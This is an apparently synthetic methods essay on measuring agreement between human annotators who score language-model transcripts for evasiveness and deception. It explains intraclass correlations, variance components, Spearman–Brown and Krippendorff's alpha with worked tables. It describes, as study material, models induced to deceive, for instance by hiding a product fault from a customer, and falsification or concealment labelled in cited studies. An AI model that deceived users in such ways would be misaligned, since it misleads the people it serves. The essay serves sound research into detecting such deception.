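# Measuring agreement between human annotators who rate language-model transcripts for signs of deception

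## What does it mean for annotators to agree about a transcript?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who independently score the same material give it the same scores. Psychologists and physicians have long measured it, because a diagnosis or behaviour rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who made it. Researchers who study deception by language models face the same problem, since they often ask several people to score transcripts in which a model may have withheld a fact or slanted an answer. The conclusions they can draw from the scores depend on how closely the annotators agree and on what kind of agreement it is.

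An imaginary study helps distinguish the senses of agreement. Researchers run a language model through a set of conversations and induce it to deceive in half of them, for instance by instructing it to hide a product fault from a customer. Four annotators, A, B, C and D, separately read the transcript of each conversation and score its evasiveness from 1 (answers every question directly) to 10 (avoids the question throughout). They are blind to the condition, meaning they are not told which transcripts come from the induced half. An annotator who knew could score the condition instead of the text, which would itself create a correlation between evasiveness scores and deception.

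### Why annotators score features

Evasiveness is a behavioural feature, meaning an observable property of a transcript, so annotators can score it without deciding whether the model lied. Lying involves an intent to mislead, which annotators can't observe in a transcript, so asking them whether the model is lying means asking them to infer that intent. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of AI agents in a game with imposters, describes labelling acts of deception in the game logs as inherently subjective because the human annotators had to infer what the imposter intended.

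In *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert spent three hours checking an automated judge's verdicts on a simulated 16-round interaction and disagreed with it on one round. In that round, the model cited a source for an evaluation metric and then proposed a threshold that the source did not contain. The judge classed this as falsification, but the expert considered it a neutral suggestion. Both verdicts were based on the same text, and rereading it would not have settled the disagreement.

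People are also bad at judging directly whether someone is lying, at least when the liar is human. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had participants read true and false accounts of what someone had been doing on a university campus. Two of their experiments, with 338 participants in total, compared ways of judging the accounts. Participants who rated truthfulness directly, using any cue they liked, gave true and false accounts almost the same scores (Cohen's d = 0.06, a standardised difference where 0 means no separation). Those who rated only how detailed each account was separated the two kinds clearly (d = 1.11). Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found a much weaker version of the same pattern in 505 autobiographical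 stories, with a d of −0.07 for the direct judgement and 0.30 for detailedness.

Rating a feature does seem to have an advantage, but its size depends heavily on the material. All of that material came from humans describing past events. A language model can write a detailed account of an event without any memory of it, so this evidence doesn't justify using detailedness to judge model transcripts. Researchers can still use the method of asking annotators about something they can see, then deciding in the analysis whether it indicates deception.

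With this method, annotators who know the purpose of the study might fall back on their hunches about liars. Verschuere and colleagues also tested this, with 150 participants who all rated detailedness. Some knew that the goal was to catch lies and others did not, but it made little difference (0.97 against 1.02). Hiding the purpose of a study may therefore matter less than hiding which condition each transcript came from.

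Researchers can collect both verdicts and descriptions. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), annotators labelled each model response as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear, and separately rated how confident it sounded, regardless of whether it was correct. *DECOR* (2026) uses categories that are only partly descriptive. Two experts sorted a model's reasoning and responses into falsification, concealment and equivocation, but the paper defines equivocation as vague framing that serves to mask problems, so annotators still have to judge purpose. "Evasiveness" has the same weakness. An annotator who suspects a cover-up will probably find a long answer evasive, so the scoring guide has to tie the word to features of the text, such as whether the reply contains the fact the user wanted.

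Annotators can agree even when asked directly whether a model is lying. Two human annotators in *Lies We Can See* reached a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement on categories, corrected for chance) of 0.79, which is high. The better argument against relying on that question alone is that two annotators can make the same wrong guess about intent and still have a high kappa.

### The parts of a rating

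Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the imaginary study had only four transcripts and produced these scores for evasiveness:

| Transcript | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| T2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| T3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| T4 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The standard way to think about such a table comes from Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, who treat every rating as a sum:

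rating = overall mean + transcript effect + annotator offset + residual disagreement

The overall mean is the general level of the scores, here 6. It has no bearing on agreement.

The transcript effect is how far a transcript's average rating across annotators lies above or below that level. It is −3 for T1 and +3 for T4. This is the part the researchers want to measure. Shrout and Fleiss use "true score" to mean only the average that a transcript would get over many repeated ratings. If people in general mistake politeness for evasiveness, that mistake is part of the true score.

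The annotator offset is an annotator's tendency to score every transcript higher or lower than the others do by the same amount. A's offset is −1, B's is +1, and C and D have none.

Residual disagreement is whatever remains. B gave T1 a 4, which equals 6 − 3 + 1, so the residual is 0. C gave T1 a 5, but 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, so the residual is +2. C's residual on T2 is −2. As a result, C scores T1 above T2, while the other three annotators score T1 below T2.

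That residual could come from C's settled view that legal disclaimers count as evasion, if T1 is full of them, or from C being tired. Shrout and Fleiss distinguish the two in theory, as an interaction between judge and target and as random error, but point out that nobody can estimate them separately when each judge rates each target once. Having the annotators score some transcripts a second time would help. The offset is visible in the table only because every annotator rated every transcript. If a different set of people had rated each transcript, a low score for T1 might reflect a mild text or a lenient reader, and the offset would become part of the residual.

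The sum also assumes an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal differences, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. On a nominal scale the categories have no order, as with "deceptive", "non-deceptive" and "unclear". An ordinal scale has order but no fixed distances. For example, the annotators in *Confidently Deceptive* also reported their confidence in their own labels as low, medium or high, and the step from low to medium may not equal the step from medium to high. A 1-to-10 evasiveness score is strictly ordinal. Taking means and subtracting offsets treats it as interval, which is a common and often tolerable simplification, but it can fail at the ends of the scale. B has already given T4 a 10. If A gave a still more evasive transcript a 9, B could not score it two points higher, and part of B's offset would reappear as residual disagreement.

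### Same order or same scores

If annotator B scores every transcript exactly two points higher than annotator A, they agree on which of any two transcripts is more evasive and by how much. Whether they agree overall depends on whether the constant two-point offset counts as disagreement.

Consistency is agreement on the relative position of transcripts, regardless of any constant offset between annotators' scores. Absolute agreement is agreement on the scores themselves, so an offset counts as error. The intraclass correlation coefficient can measure either kind. It estimates the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated (the next section gives its formulas). A and B's scores on the first three transcripts are (2, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 8), the same pairs used as an example in *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, a guide from the makers of the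 statistics program MedCalc. For these pairs, the coefficient is 1.0 for consistency and 0.67 for absolute agreement.

The lower figure also depends on how much the transcripts differ from one another. Adding T4, where the scores are 8 and 10, raises absolute agreement to 0.77 even though A and B still differ by two points, because that gap is now a smaller part of the total variation in scores. In a second example from MedCalc, two cardiologists differ by two or three percentage points on ten patients whose values range from 35 to 75, and absolute agreement is 0.98.

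Consistency is also a little stricter here than in everyday use. Suppose one annotator scores four transcripts 1, 4, 7 and 10, and another, who avoids the ends of the scale, scores them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The two annotators rank the transcripts identically and have the same mean score, but the consistency coefficient is only 0.60. The coefficient ignores a constant difference between annotators, but the gaps between the second annotator's scores are a third the size of the first's, which lowers it. Measuring agreement on order alone requires a statistic that uses only the ranks.

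Which kind of agreement matters depends on how researchers use the scores. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, distinguish absolute inferences, which compare a score with a fixed criterion, from relative inferences, which concern a transcript's position relative to others. If the researchers flag every transcript that scores 6 or more, A flags two of the four and B flags three, so the offset changes the outcome. If they ask whether the induced transcripts score higher on average than the others, A and B give the same answer, because a constant added to both halves drops out of the difference. This holds as long as the same annotators rate both halves.

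Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency counts as reliability. In the 1970s John Bartko held that it never does for human raters. Shrout and Fleiss called this restriction unwarranted and gave a convincing counterexample. When one fixed set of judges does all the rating and the researcher only correlates the mean rating with some other variable, differences in how high the judges tend to score cannot affect the correlation. A coefficient that penalises those differences therefore understates how good the ratings are for that purpose. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) calls such differences "bias" and recommends reporting both the consistency and the agreement coefficient whenever they are present. That seems the right default for transcript studies, where the same scores are often used to compare conditions and later to set a cut-off.

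### One annotator or the mean of four

The reliability of ratings is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between transcripts rather than differences between annotators. The mean score of a panel is usually more reliable than a single annotator's score.

T1 and T2 show why. A researcher who hired only C would conclude that T1 is more evasive. The panel means, 3 for T1 and 5 for T2, rank the transcripts as the other three annotators did, because C's ratings carry only a quarter of the weight. Ten Hove and colleagues give the general rule, which is that averaging divides the error variance by the number of ratings. For the scores in the table, the consistency coefficient is 0.78 for one annotator and 0.93 for the mean of all four.

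The larger number is correct only if the researchers go on to use panel means. Suppose all four annotators score a first batch of fifty transcripts, and annotator A alone then scores another five hundred. Those five hundred scores have the reliability of a single annotator, however reliable the panel's means were on the first batch.

A reliability figure is also specific to the feature being rated. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts rated conversations on several components of empathy. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient), ranged from 0.29 on one component to 0.78 on another. It would make little sense to call those experts reliable or unreliable in general. Similarly, the four annotators who agree about evasiveness could disagree about hedging.

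### Whether the feature indicates deception

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the annotators share, and agreement doesn't show that evasiveness is related to deception. That is a question of validity, which is whether a score indicates what researchers want to use it for. A cautious model might dodge questions in both halves of the study. A model that lies fluently might give a short, direct, false answer and get a 1 from every annotator. In either case, the four annotators could agree perfectly on order and on scores, and the scores would be useless for finding deception. Gaze aversion is a well-known example from human lie detection. Many people believe that liars look away, but when Verschuere and colleagues had viewers rate gaze aversion in videotaped statements, the ratings barely separated lies from truths.

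Researchers can answer the questions about order and scores from the ratings alone. To assess validity, they also need outside information, which in the imaginary study is the list of runs in which they induced deception. That list is an imperfect standard, since a model may ignore the inducement or deceive without one.

Reliability limits validity, as ten Hove and colleagues note. If most of the variation in the scores comes from who did the scoring, the scores can correlate only weakly with deception, even if evasiveness could be a good sign of it when rated by better annotators. A weak correlation between unreliable scores and deception is therefore hard to interpret, because the feature may be a poor sign or the study may have measured it badly.

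## Which intraclass correlation fits the study?

An intraclass correlation for transcript scores can count consistent differences in how high annotators score as error or ignore them, and it can describe one annotator's score or the mean of a panel. These choices make a large difference. Shrout and Fleiss computed six coefficients from one small table of four judges' ratings and got values from 0.17 to 0.91. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability* (Koo and Li, 2016) suggests calling values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.9 excellent, so taken at face value, the same judges' reliability would be poor by one coefficient and excellent by another.

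Ten Hove and colleagues point out that researchers who want to defend a rating protocol may be tempted to pick whichever coefficient makes it look most reliable. They want researchers to choose a coefficient based on how they will use the scores. There are many coefficients, but the choice is easier than it may seem because all of them are ratios of the same three variances.

### Estimating the three variances

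In the model from the previous section, a rating is the sum of an overall mean, a transcript effect, an annotator offset and residual disagreement. The mean is constant, and the other three parts have variances σₜ² (transcripts), σₐ² (annotators) and σₑ² (residual). If these three parts are independent, the variance of a single rating is σₜ² + σₐ² + σₑ².

Two annotators who score the same transcript share its transcript effect and nothing else, so the covariance of their scores is σₜ². Dividing that by the total variance gives the correlation between their scores:

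σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₐ² + σₑ²)

This is the absolute-agreement coefficient for one annotator. Dropping σₐ² from the denominator gives the consistency coefficient. Dividing the error terms by k, the number of annotators whose scores are averaged, gives the coefficients for panel means.

Researchers can't observe these variances directly, so they estimate them with analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a table of scores by source and expresses each portion as a mean square (a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations free to vary). Suppose k annotators each score the same n transcripts. A transcript's mean score then contains its transcript effect, the average of the k offsets and the average of k residuals. Because the same people scored every transcript, the average offset is the same for all of them and doesn't contribute to the variance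 of the transcript means, which is σₜ² + σₑ²/k. The between-transcripts mean square, which Shrout and Fleiss abbreviate as BMS, is k times the sample variance of these means, so its expected value is kσₜ² + σₑ².

The same reasoning works for the columns of the table. The between-annotators mean square (JMS, where J stands for judges) has expected value nσₐ² + σₑ². The variation that remains after removing both transcript and annotator differences gives the residual mean square (EMS), with expected value σₑ². Solving for the variances gives:

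- σₜ² ≈ (BMS − EMS) / k
- σₐ² ≈ (JMS − EMS) / n
- σₑ² ≈ EMS

### Six transcripts and four annotators

Shrout and Fleiss illustrate the coefficients with four judges' ratings of six unnamed targets. Suppose that the targets are transcripts and the ratings are evasiveness scores:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
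| Transcript 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Transcript 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| Transcript 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| Transcript 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| Transcript 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The annotators use the scale differently. Annotator 1 averages more than five points above annotator 2, and annotator 1's lowest score is higher than annotator 2's highest. The four annotators agree much better about which transcripts are evasive. All four gave transcript 5 their top score, although annotator 3 scored transcript 3 equally high.

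The sum of squares for the transcripts is four times the sum of the squared differences between the six transcript means and 5.29, since each mean stands for four scores. This comes to 56.21. Six means have five degrees of freedom, so BMS is 56.21/5 = 11.24. For the annotators, the sum of squares is 97.46 with three degrees of freedom, so JMS is 32.49. All 24 scores together have a sum of squares of 168.96 around 5.29. Subtracting the transcript and annotator sums of squares leaves 15.29 for the residual, with 15 degrees of freedom, so EMS is 1.02.

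| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 11.24 | (11.24 − 1.02)/4 = 2.56 | 29% | 1.6 |
| Annotators | 32.49 | (32.49 − 1.02)/6 = 5.24 | 59% | 2.3 |
| Residual | 1.02 | 1.02 | 12% | 1.0 |

Well over half of the variance in a single score comes from some annotators scoring consistently higher than others. The residual variance is small, so the annotators' scores largely agree once these offsets are removed.

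### The formulas and their two sets of names

Shrout and Fleiss name each coefficient with two symbols. The first is the number of the study design they assume, and the second is 1 for a single rating or k for a mean. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, use letters instead, A for absolute agreement and C for consistency. Both conventions are widely used, and their formulas are identical. In the table below, WMS is the within-transcript mean square, which measures the variation among the scores each transcript received and is 6.26 for these data.

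| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Variance ratio | Mean-square formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₐ² + σₑ²) | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)WMS) | 0.17 |
| ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | σₜ² / (σₜ² + (σₐ² + σₑ²)/k) | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₐ² + σₑ²) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.29 |
| ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | σₜ² / (σₜ² + (σₐ² + σₑ²)/k) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.62 |
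| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS) | 0.71 |
| ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²/k) | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 0.91 |

Substituting the estimates into the ratios gives the mean-square formulas. ICC(2,1) is 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02) = 2.56/8.82 = 0.29, and ICC(3,1) is 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) = 0.71.

Anyone copying the formulas from a secondary source should check them against the original. Koo and Li's table has k + 1 instead of k − 1 in the formula for ICC(1,1), which would change an ICC of 0.17 to 0.12.

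ICC(1,1) and ICC(2,1) have the same variance ratio but different values, because they assume different designs. ICC(1,1) is for a study in which every transcript has its own set of annotators. Offsets and residual disagreement then merge into one within-transcript variance, which WMS estimates, and the estimate of transcript variance is (BMS − WMS)/k. If 24 different people had produced the 24 scores, 0.17 would be the right estimate for a single annotator, and no consistency coefficient would exist. In the handbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation: A Measure of Raters' Agreement*, the statistician Kilem Gwet lists four designs that could have produced this same table. In one of them, each annotator scores a separate group of transcripts, so the data contain no information about agreement between annotators.

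Applying ICC(1,1) to a fully crossed study is a mistake, and Liljequist and colleagues show what goes wrong. With offsets present, the formula estimates

(σₜ² − σₐ²/k) / (σₜ² + σₐ² + σₑ² − σₐ²/k)

For the six transcripts, this is (2.56 − 1.31) / (8.82 − 1.31) = 0.17. It subtracts a quarter of the annotator variance from both the numerator and the denominator, so the result measures neither the agreement nor the consistency of the annotators. The error always makes the study look worse than it is, which makes it less dangerous than some others, but it can lead researchers to throw away usable scores.

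### What is scored and what counts as error

For a fully crossed study that leaves four coefficients:

| | One annotator's score | Mean of four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) = 0.29 | ICC(2,4) = 0.62 |
| Consistency | ICC(3,1) = 0.71 | ICC(3,4) = 0.91 |

Each transcript's score is one person's rating in the left column (1) and a panel mean in the right column (k). Using the panel mean leaves the transcript variance at 2.56 but cuts the error variance to a quarter of its size. Moving from agreement to consistency keeps the same scores and people but stops counting the annotator variance of 5.24 as error, which removes it from the denominator.

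Averaging across annotators and disregarding differences in their overall levels can produce similar coefficients for unrelated reasons. ICC(2,4) is 0.62 and describes the mean rating of a four-person panel, whose level still depends on who sat on the panel. Averaging four offsets leaves a variance of 5.24/4 = 1.31, so a new panel of four would typically score about 1.1 points above or below the long-run average of all such panels. ICC(3,1) is 0.71 and describes a single annotator whose overall level the researchers have decided to disregard.

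Researchers can disregard offsets between annotators, meaning consistent differences in how high they score, only if the analysis removes them. Suppose that after a pilot like this one, each of the four annotators scores fifty new transcripts, and the researchers want to know whether evasiveness correlates with some other measure of each transcript. If they put all 200 scores into one correlation, a high score may reflect an evasive transcript or just annotator 1's tendency to score high. Shrout and Fleiss say that the right coefficient in this case is ICC(2,1), which is 0.29 in the pilot. If the researchers instead compute the correlation within each annotator's fifty transcripts and pool the results, the offsets drop out and ICC(3,1) applies, which is 0.71. The same holds for comparing experimental conditions, provided that each annotator scores transcripts from every condition.

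Shrout and Fleiss conclude that when a pilot shows a large gap between ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), researchers may have to use the within-annotator analysis, even though it is more complicated and leaves fewer degrees of freedom. The gap between 0.29 and 0.71 is certainly large enough.

### From one annotator to a panel

The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of one annotator's score into that of a mean. If one score has reliability r, the mean of m scores has reliability

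m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For the six transcripts and m = 4, the formula gives 4 × 0.29 / (1 + 3 × 0.29) = 1.16/1.87 = 0.62, which equals ICC(2,4). Starting from 0.71, it gives 0.91. The formula is the variance ratio with the error divided by m, rewritten so that the variances cancel.

The number m need not equal the number of annotators in the study, so researchers can use a pilot to decide how many people to hire. Turned round, the formula says that a target reliability R needs at least

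R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

annotators per transcript. Reaching 0.75 for absolute agreement from r = 0.29 takes 7.4, so eight annotators. For consistency, with r = 0.71, two are enough. If the researchers can arrange the analysis so that offsets don't matter, they need a quarter of the labour.

Shrout and Fleiss recommend a more cautious version, in which r is the lower limit of the confidence interval from the pilot. For ICC(2,1) in this example, their interval formula gives a lower limit of about 0.02, so the study would need roughly 150 annotators, an impractical number. This suggests that six transcripts are far too few to plan a study on.

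### When the panel figure misleads

ICC(2,k) is the right figure when every score in the analysis is the mean of k annotators' ratings and the level of the scores matters. The level matters if a team applies a cut-off to its panel means or compares them with those of another laboratory's panel. If the same k annotators score every transcript and only the relative position of transcripts matters, ICC(3,k) is more suitable.

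ICC(2,k) is misleading when later transcripts will have only one annotator, like the five hundred that annotator A scored alone in the previous section. Ten Hove and colleagues give the example of an instrument for assessing how well trainee clinicians discuss care planning with patients. Two raters assessed each of the 29 trainees in the validation study, but in practice one rater will assess each trainee and decide whether their skills are sufficient, so the right coefficient is ICC(A,1).

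In many studies, some subjects are scored by more raters than others. Ten Hove and colleagues describe a study of parenting in which four raters scored about 20% of the parents and a single rater scored each of the rest. Reporting ICC(2,4) for that study would treat every score as the mean of four ratings. The error variance depends on the harmonic mean of the number of raters per parent, which is only 1.18 with those proportions. With the variances from the six transcripts, the same mixture would have an absolute-agreement reliability of 0.32, much closer to the 0.29 for one annotator than to the 0.62 for the mean of four.

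The mistake can also occur when interpreting a correctly calculated coefficient. Shrout and Fleiss discuss a 1972 study by Bayes, who related ratings of interpersonal warmth to nonverbal behaviour. Thirty observers rated 15 people, and Bayes used the mean of all thirty observers' ratings in her analysis, so she correctly reported the reliability of that mean, 0.90. But she then generalised her findings to individual observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to 0.90 gives about 0.23 for a single observer. Researchers studying deception could easily make the same mistake by finding that a large panel's mean rating tracks deception and then concluding that a single reader can detect it in a transcript.

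### The case for k-rater reliability

Researchers in natural language processing tend to make the opposite mistake. They often average several crowdworkers' ratings and publish only the averages, but then report how well individual workers agree. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that this understates the quality of the data people actually use. They propose also reporting k-rater reliability for such datasets, meaning the chance-adjusted agreement between replications of the aggregated ratings. This involves having a second panel rate the same items and checking how well the two sets of averages agree.

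Wong and Paritosh tried this on WordSim-353, a benchmark for programs that judge how similar two words are. It consists of 353 word pairs, each with a similarity score that is the mean of 13 people's ratings on a ten-point scale. They collected new ratings twice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the original instructions and 13 ratings per pair each time. Their one departure from the original was to limit how many pairs each worker could rate, whereas the same 13 people had originally rated every pair.

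To measure reliability for a panel of size k, Wong and Paritosh randomly drew k ratings per pair from each replication, averaged them and computed Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13. Applying Spearman–Brown to 0.574 predicts nearly the same value for 13 ratings, 0.946. In a harder test, they gave the formula only two ratings per pair from one replication, and its predictions still followed the measured curve closely up to 13. On the original data, which had no replication, the intraclass correlation was 0.590 for one rating and 0.950 for the mean of 13. A bootstrap, which simulates a second panel by resampling each pair's existing ratings, gave 0.953.

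This is good evidence that the arithmetic of averaging works on real ratings. But the two replications used the same platform and instructions, so they show only how well one crowd reproduces its own averages. A panel of deception researchers and a panel of crowdworkers might each have reproducible averages and still differ from one another.

The proposal matters most for studies that combine ratings without averaging them. Suppose five annotators vote on whether a transcript is evasive and the majority decides. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that derives the reliability of a majority vote from that of the individual votes, and the intraclass formulas apply only to means of numerical ratings. Replication works for any rule, but it doubles the cost of annotation.

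Some readers will be uneasy about raising reliability from 0.57 to 0.94 by collecting more ratings instead of improving the instructions. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures. The single-rater figure describes the labelling process, and the k-rater figure describes the resulting data. This advice seems right for transcript studies. If the single-rater figure is low and the k-rater figure is high, readers can see that the mean ratings are usable and that the scoring guide may need work.

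### Are the annotators fixed or random?

Shrout and Fleiss use ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) when the annotators are a random sample from a larger population and researchers want to generalise to others who might have done the job. They use ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) when the annotators are fixed, meaning that they are the only ones of interest. They therefore pair agreement with random annotators and consistency with fixed ones. McGraw and Wong also allow agreement with fixed annotators and consistency with random ones, which gives ten forms instead of six.

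Koo and Li recommend the two-way random model if the results should apply to any raters with the same characteristics as those in the study, and the two-way mixed model if the selected raters are the only ones of interest. In the mixed model, the subjects are a sample but the raters are fixed, so the results don't carry over to other raters, even similar ones. Under this rule, a team that plans to publish its evasiveness guide for others to use needs the random model. A team whose own three members will score every transcript in the project could choose the mixed model.

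Choosing between the random and mixed models doesn't change the coefficient. Koo and Li note that both models use the same formula once a researcher has chosen agreement or consistency, and that the difference lies in the study's design and how the result is interpreted. Liljequist and colleagues argue that researchers analysing a reliability study needn't choose between the models at all. They object that the fixed model requires the annotators' offsets to add up to zero, and likewise each transcript's interaction terms (the ways in which particular annotators react to that transcript). Real annotators have no reason to balance out, since all three members of a team might be harsh scorers. The restriction on offsets also doesn't affect the calculation, because adding the same constant to every offset leaves all the mean squares unchanged.

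They propose a procedure in place of a model. Researchers first compute ICC(1), ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) from the same table. If the three values are within a few percent of each other, offsets are probably negligible. If the consistency coefficient, ICC(C,1), is clearly larger than the agreement coefficient, ICC(A,1), offsets are present, and they recommend discarding ICC(1) and reporting the other two. An F-test comparing JMS with EMS serves as a check.

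Their example uses recordings of muscle activity from ten people on three days. The three coefficients were 0.706, 0.708 and 0.720, and the F-value was 1.6 (p = 0.23), so the day of measurement made little difference. For the six transcripts, the rater made a large difference. The coefficients are 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71, and the F-value is 32.49/1.02, or about 32.

The expected value of F in the F-test is 1 + nσₐ²/σₑ², so it grows with the number of transcripts even when the offsets stay the same size. If the standard deviation of the offsets is only a third of that of the residual disagreement, F should be around 2 with ten transcripts and around 12 with a hundred. Liljequist and colleagues therefore advise looking at the estimated size of the offsets as well. Switching to ICC(1) when the test doesn't detect offsets has little benefit, because ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) are valid for a fully crossed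 study with or without them.

Ten Hove and colleagues also argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed when measuring reliability, for three reasons. First, the people in a study are almost never the entire population of possible raters, because others could be trained. Second, the fixed model assumes that every possible rater scores everything, which few studies can arrange. Third, an intraclass correlation generalises from a sample to a population, so if the sample already is the population, it's unclear what the generalisation means.

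Ten Hove and colleagues treat raters as random even when they look fixed. The justices of the US Supreme Court, for example, change slowly, and other people could fill their seats. They also count a convenience sample as a sample, because someone repeating the study would use other people, although researchers sometimes call such raters fixed because they didn't draw them at random. Many deception studies use convenience samples, which are a poor basis for generalising. Four colleagues from one laboratory who have talked about evasive models for months will probably agree more closely than four strangers with the same guide, and no choice of coefficient can correct for that.

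The strict fixed model also makes ICC(3,k) harder to justify. Shrout and Fleiss could derive it only by assuming that annotators and transcripts don't interact, which means that all annotators see the same differences between transcripts, apart from random error. This is hard to believe for a feature like evasiveness, since annotators may disagree about whether legal disclaimers count. If the annotators are random, these disagreements are part of σₑ², and the same formula needs no extra assumption. The panel figure of 0.91 is therefore easier to defend as ICC(C,4) with random annotators than as ICC(3,4) in its original sense.

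On balance, ten Hove and colleagues' default of treating annotators as random is the better one. Transcript researchers nearly always want to draw conclusions about how people in general, or at least trained annotators, would score evasiveness. They can then choose between agreement and consistency according to whether offsets between annotators affect the analysis. A team that cares only about its own members' judgements can also treat them as random, because the formulas give the same values as for fixed annotators.

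### What a report must state

The statement "the ICC was 0.71" could describe any cell of the four-way table. *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), a paper on how health researchers use these statistics, reports that many articles give too little detail about their coefficients and that researchers seem to misunderstand how to select them.

Koo and Li ask for the following items, to which the number of annotators belongs as part of the type:

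- **Model:** one-way random, two-way random or two-way mixed.
- **Type:** single rating or mean of k ratings, with the value of k.
- **Definition:** absolute agreement or consistency.
- **Software:** the program and its version. SPSS, for example, makes the user select a model and a definition before it prints a coefficient, so naming the program alone doesn't identify the result.
- **Interval:** the 95% confidence interval beside the estimate.

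Ten Hove and colleagues would also report the variance components, which take up one line and let readers compute the coefficient that suits their purpose. Someone who plans to use two annotators can use the components from the example to calculate absolute agreement for a panel of two as 2.56 / (2.56 + (5.24 + 1.02)/2) = 0.45. Ten Hove and colleagues also insist that the ratings be independent. If the annotators compared notes before finalizing their scores, a coefficient computed from those scores no longer measures reliability.

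For the six transcripts, a complete statement could read as follows, with the name and version of the software added:

> Four annotators independently scored all six transcripts. Under a two-way random-effects model for absolute agreement, ICC(2,1) was 0.29 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.76) for one annotator's score, and ICC(2,4) was 0.62 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.93) for the mean of the four annotators' scores. Consistency for one annotator's score, ICC(C,1), was 0.71 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.95). The variance components were 2.56 for transcripts, 5.24 for annotators and 1.02 for the residual.

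Koo and Li apply their reliability labels to the confidence interval rather than the point estimate. By that standard, the reliability of one annotator's score in this example could be anywhere from poor to good.

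## When should Krippendorff's alpha or another coefficient be used for ordinal ratings?

The intraclass correlation treats the steps of an evasiveness scale as equal, but they may not be. Researchers with ordinal scores therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which lets them choose how much each disagreement counts. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the branch of communication research in which people classify or score texts such as newspaper articles.

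### Calculating alpha

Alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average disagreement between scores for the same transcript. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average disagreement between scores paired at random, regardless of transcript or annotator. Alpha is 1 if the annotators agree perfectly, 0 if their scores match no better than random pairs, and negative if they match worse.

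*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives steps that are easy to follow by hand. Suppose two annotators score five transcripts for evasiveness from 1 (direct) to 3 (evasive), and their paired scores are (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,3) and (2,3). The annotators agree on three transcripts and differ by one point on the other two.

The pairs go into a coincidence table, which counts how often each combination of scores occurs. Each transcript's pair goes in twice, once in each order, because the order of the annotators doesn't matter for alpha. The pair (1,1) adds two to the top left cell, and the pair (1,2) adds one each to cells (1,2) and (2,1).

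| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The researcher then chooses a distance, δ², between any two scores c and k. The nominal distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they don't. The interval distance is (c − k)². The ordinal distance is

δ²(c,k) = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²

where n_c is the number of times score c occurs, and the sum includes every score from c to k. Here the distance between 1 and 2 is (3 + 4 − 3.5)² = 12.25, and so is the distance between 2 and 3. Between 1 and 3 it is (3 + 4 + 3 − 3)² = 49. The formula is less strange than it looks. If all ten scores stand in a line from lowest to highest, the 1s have an average place of 2, the 2s of 5.5 and the 3s of 9, and the ordinal distance is the squared difference between these places.

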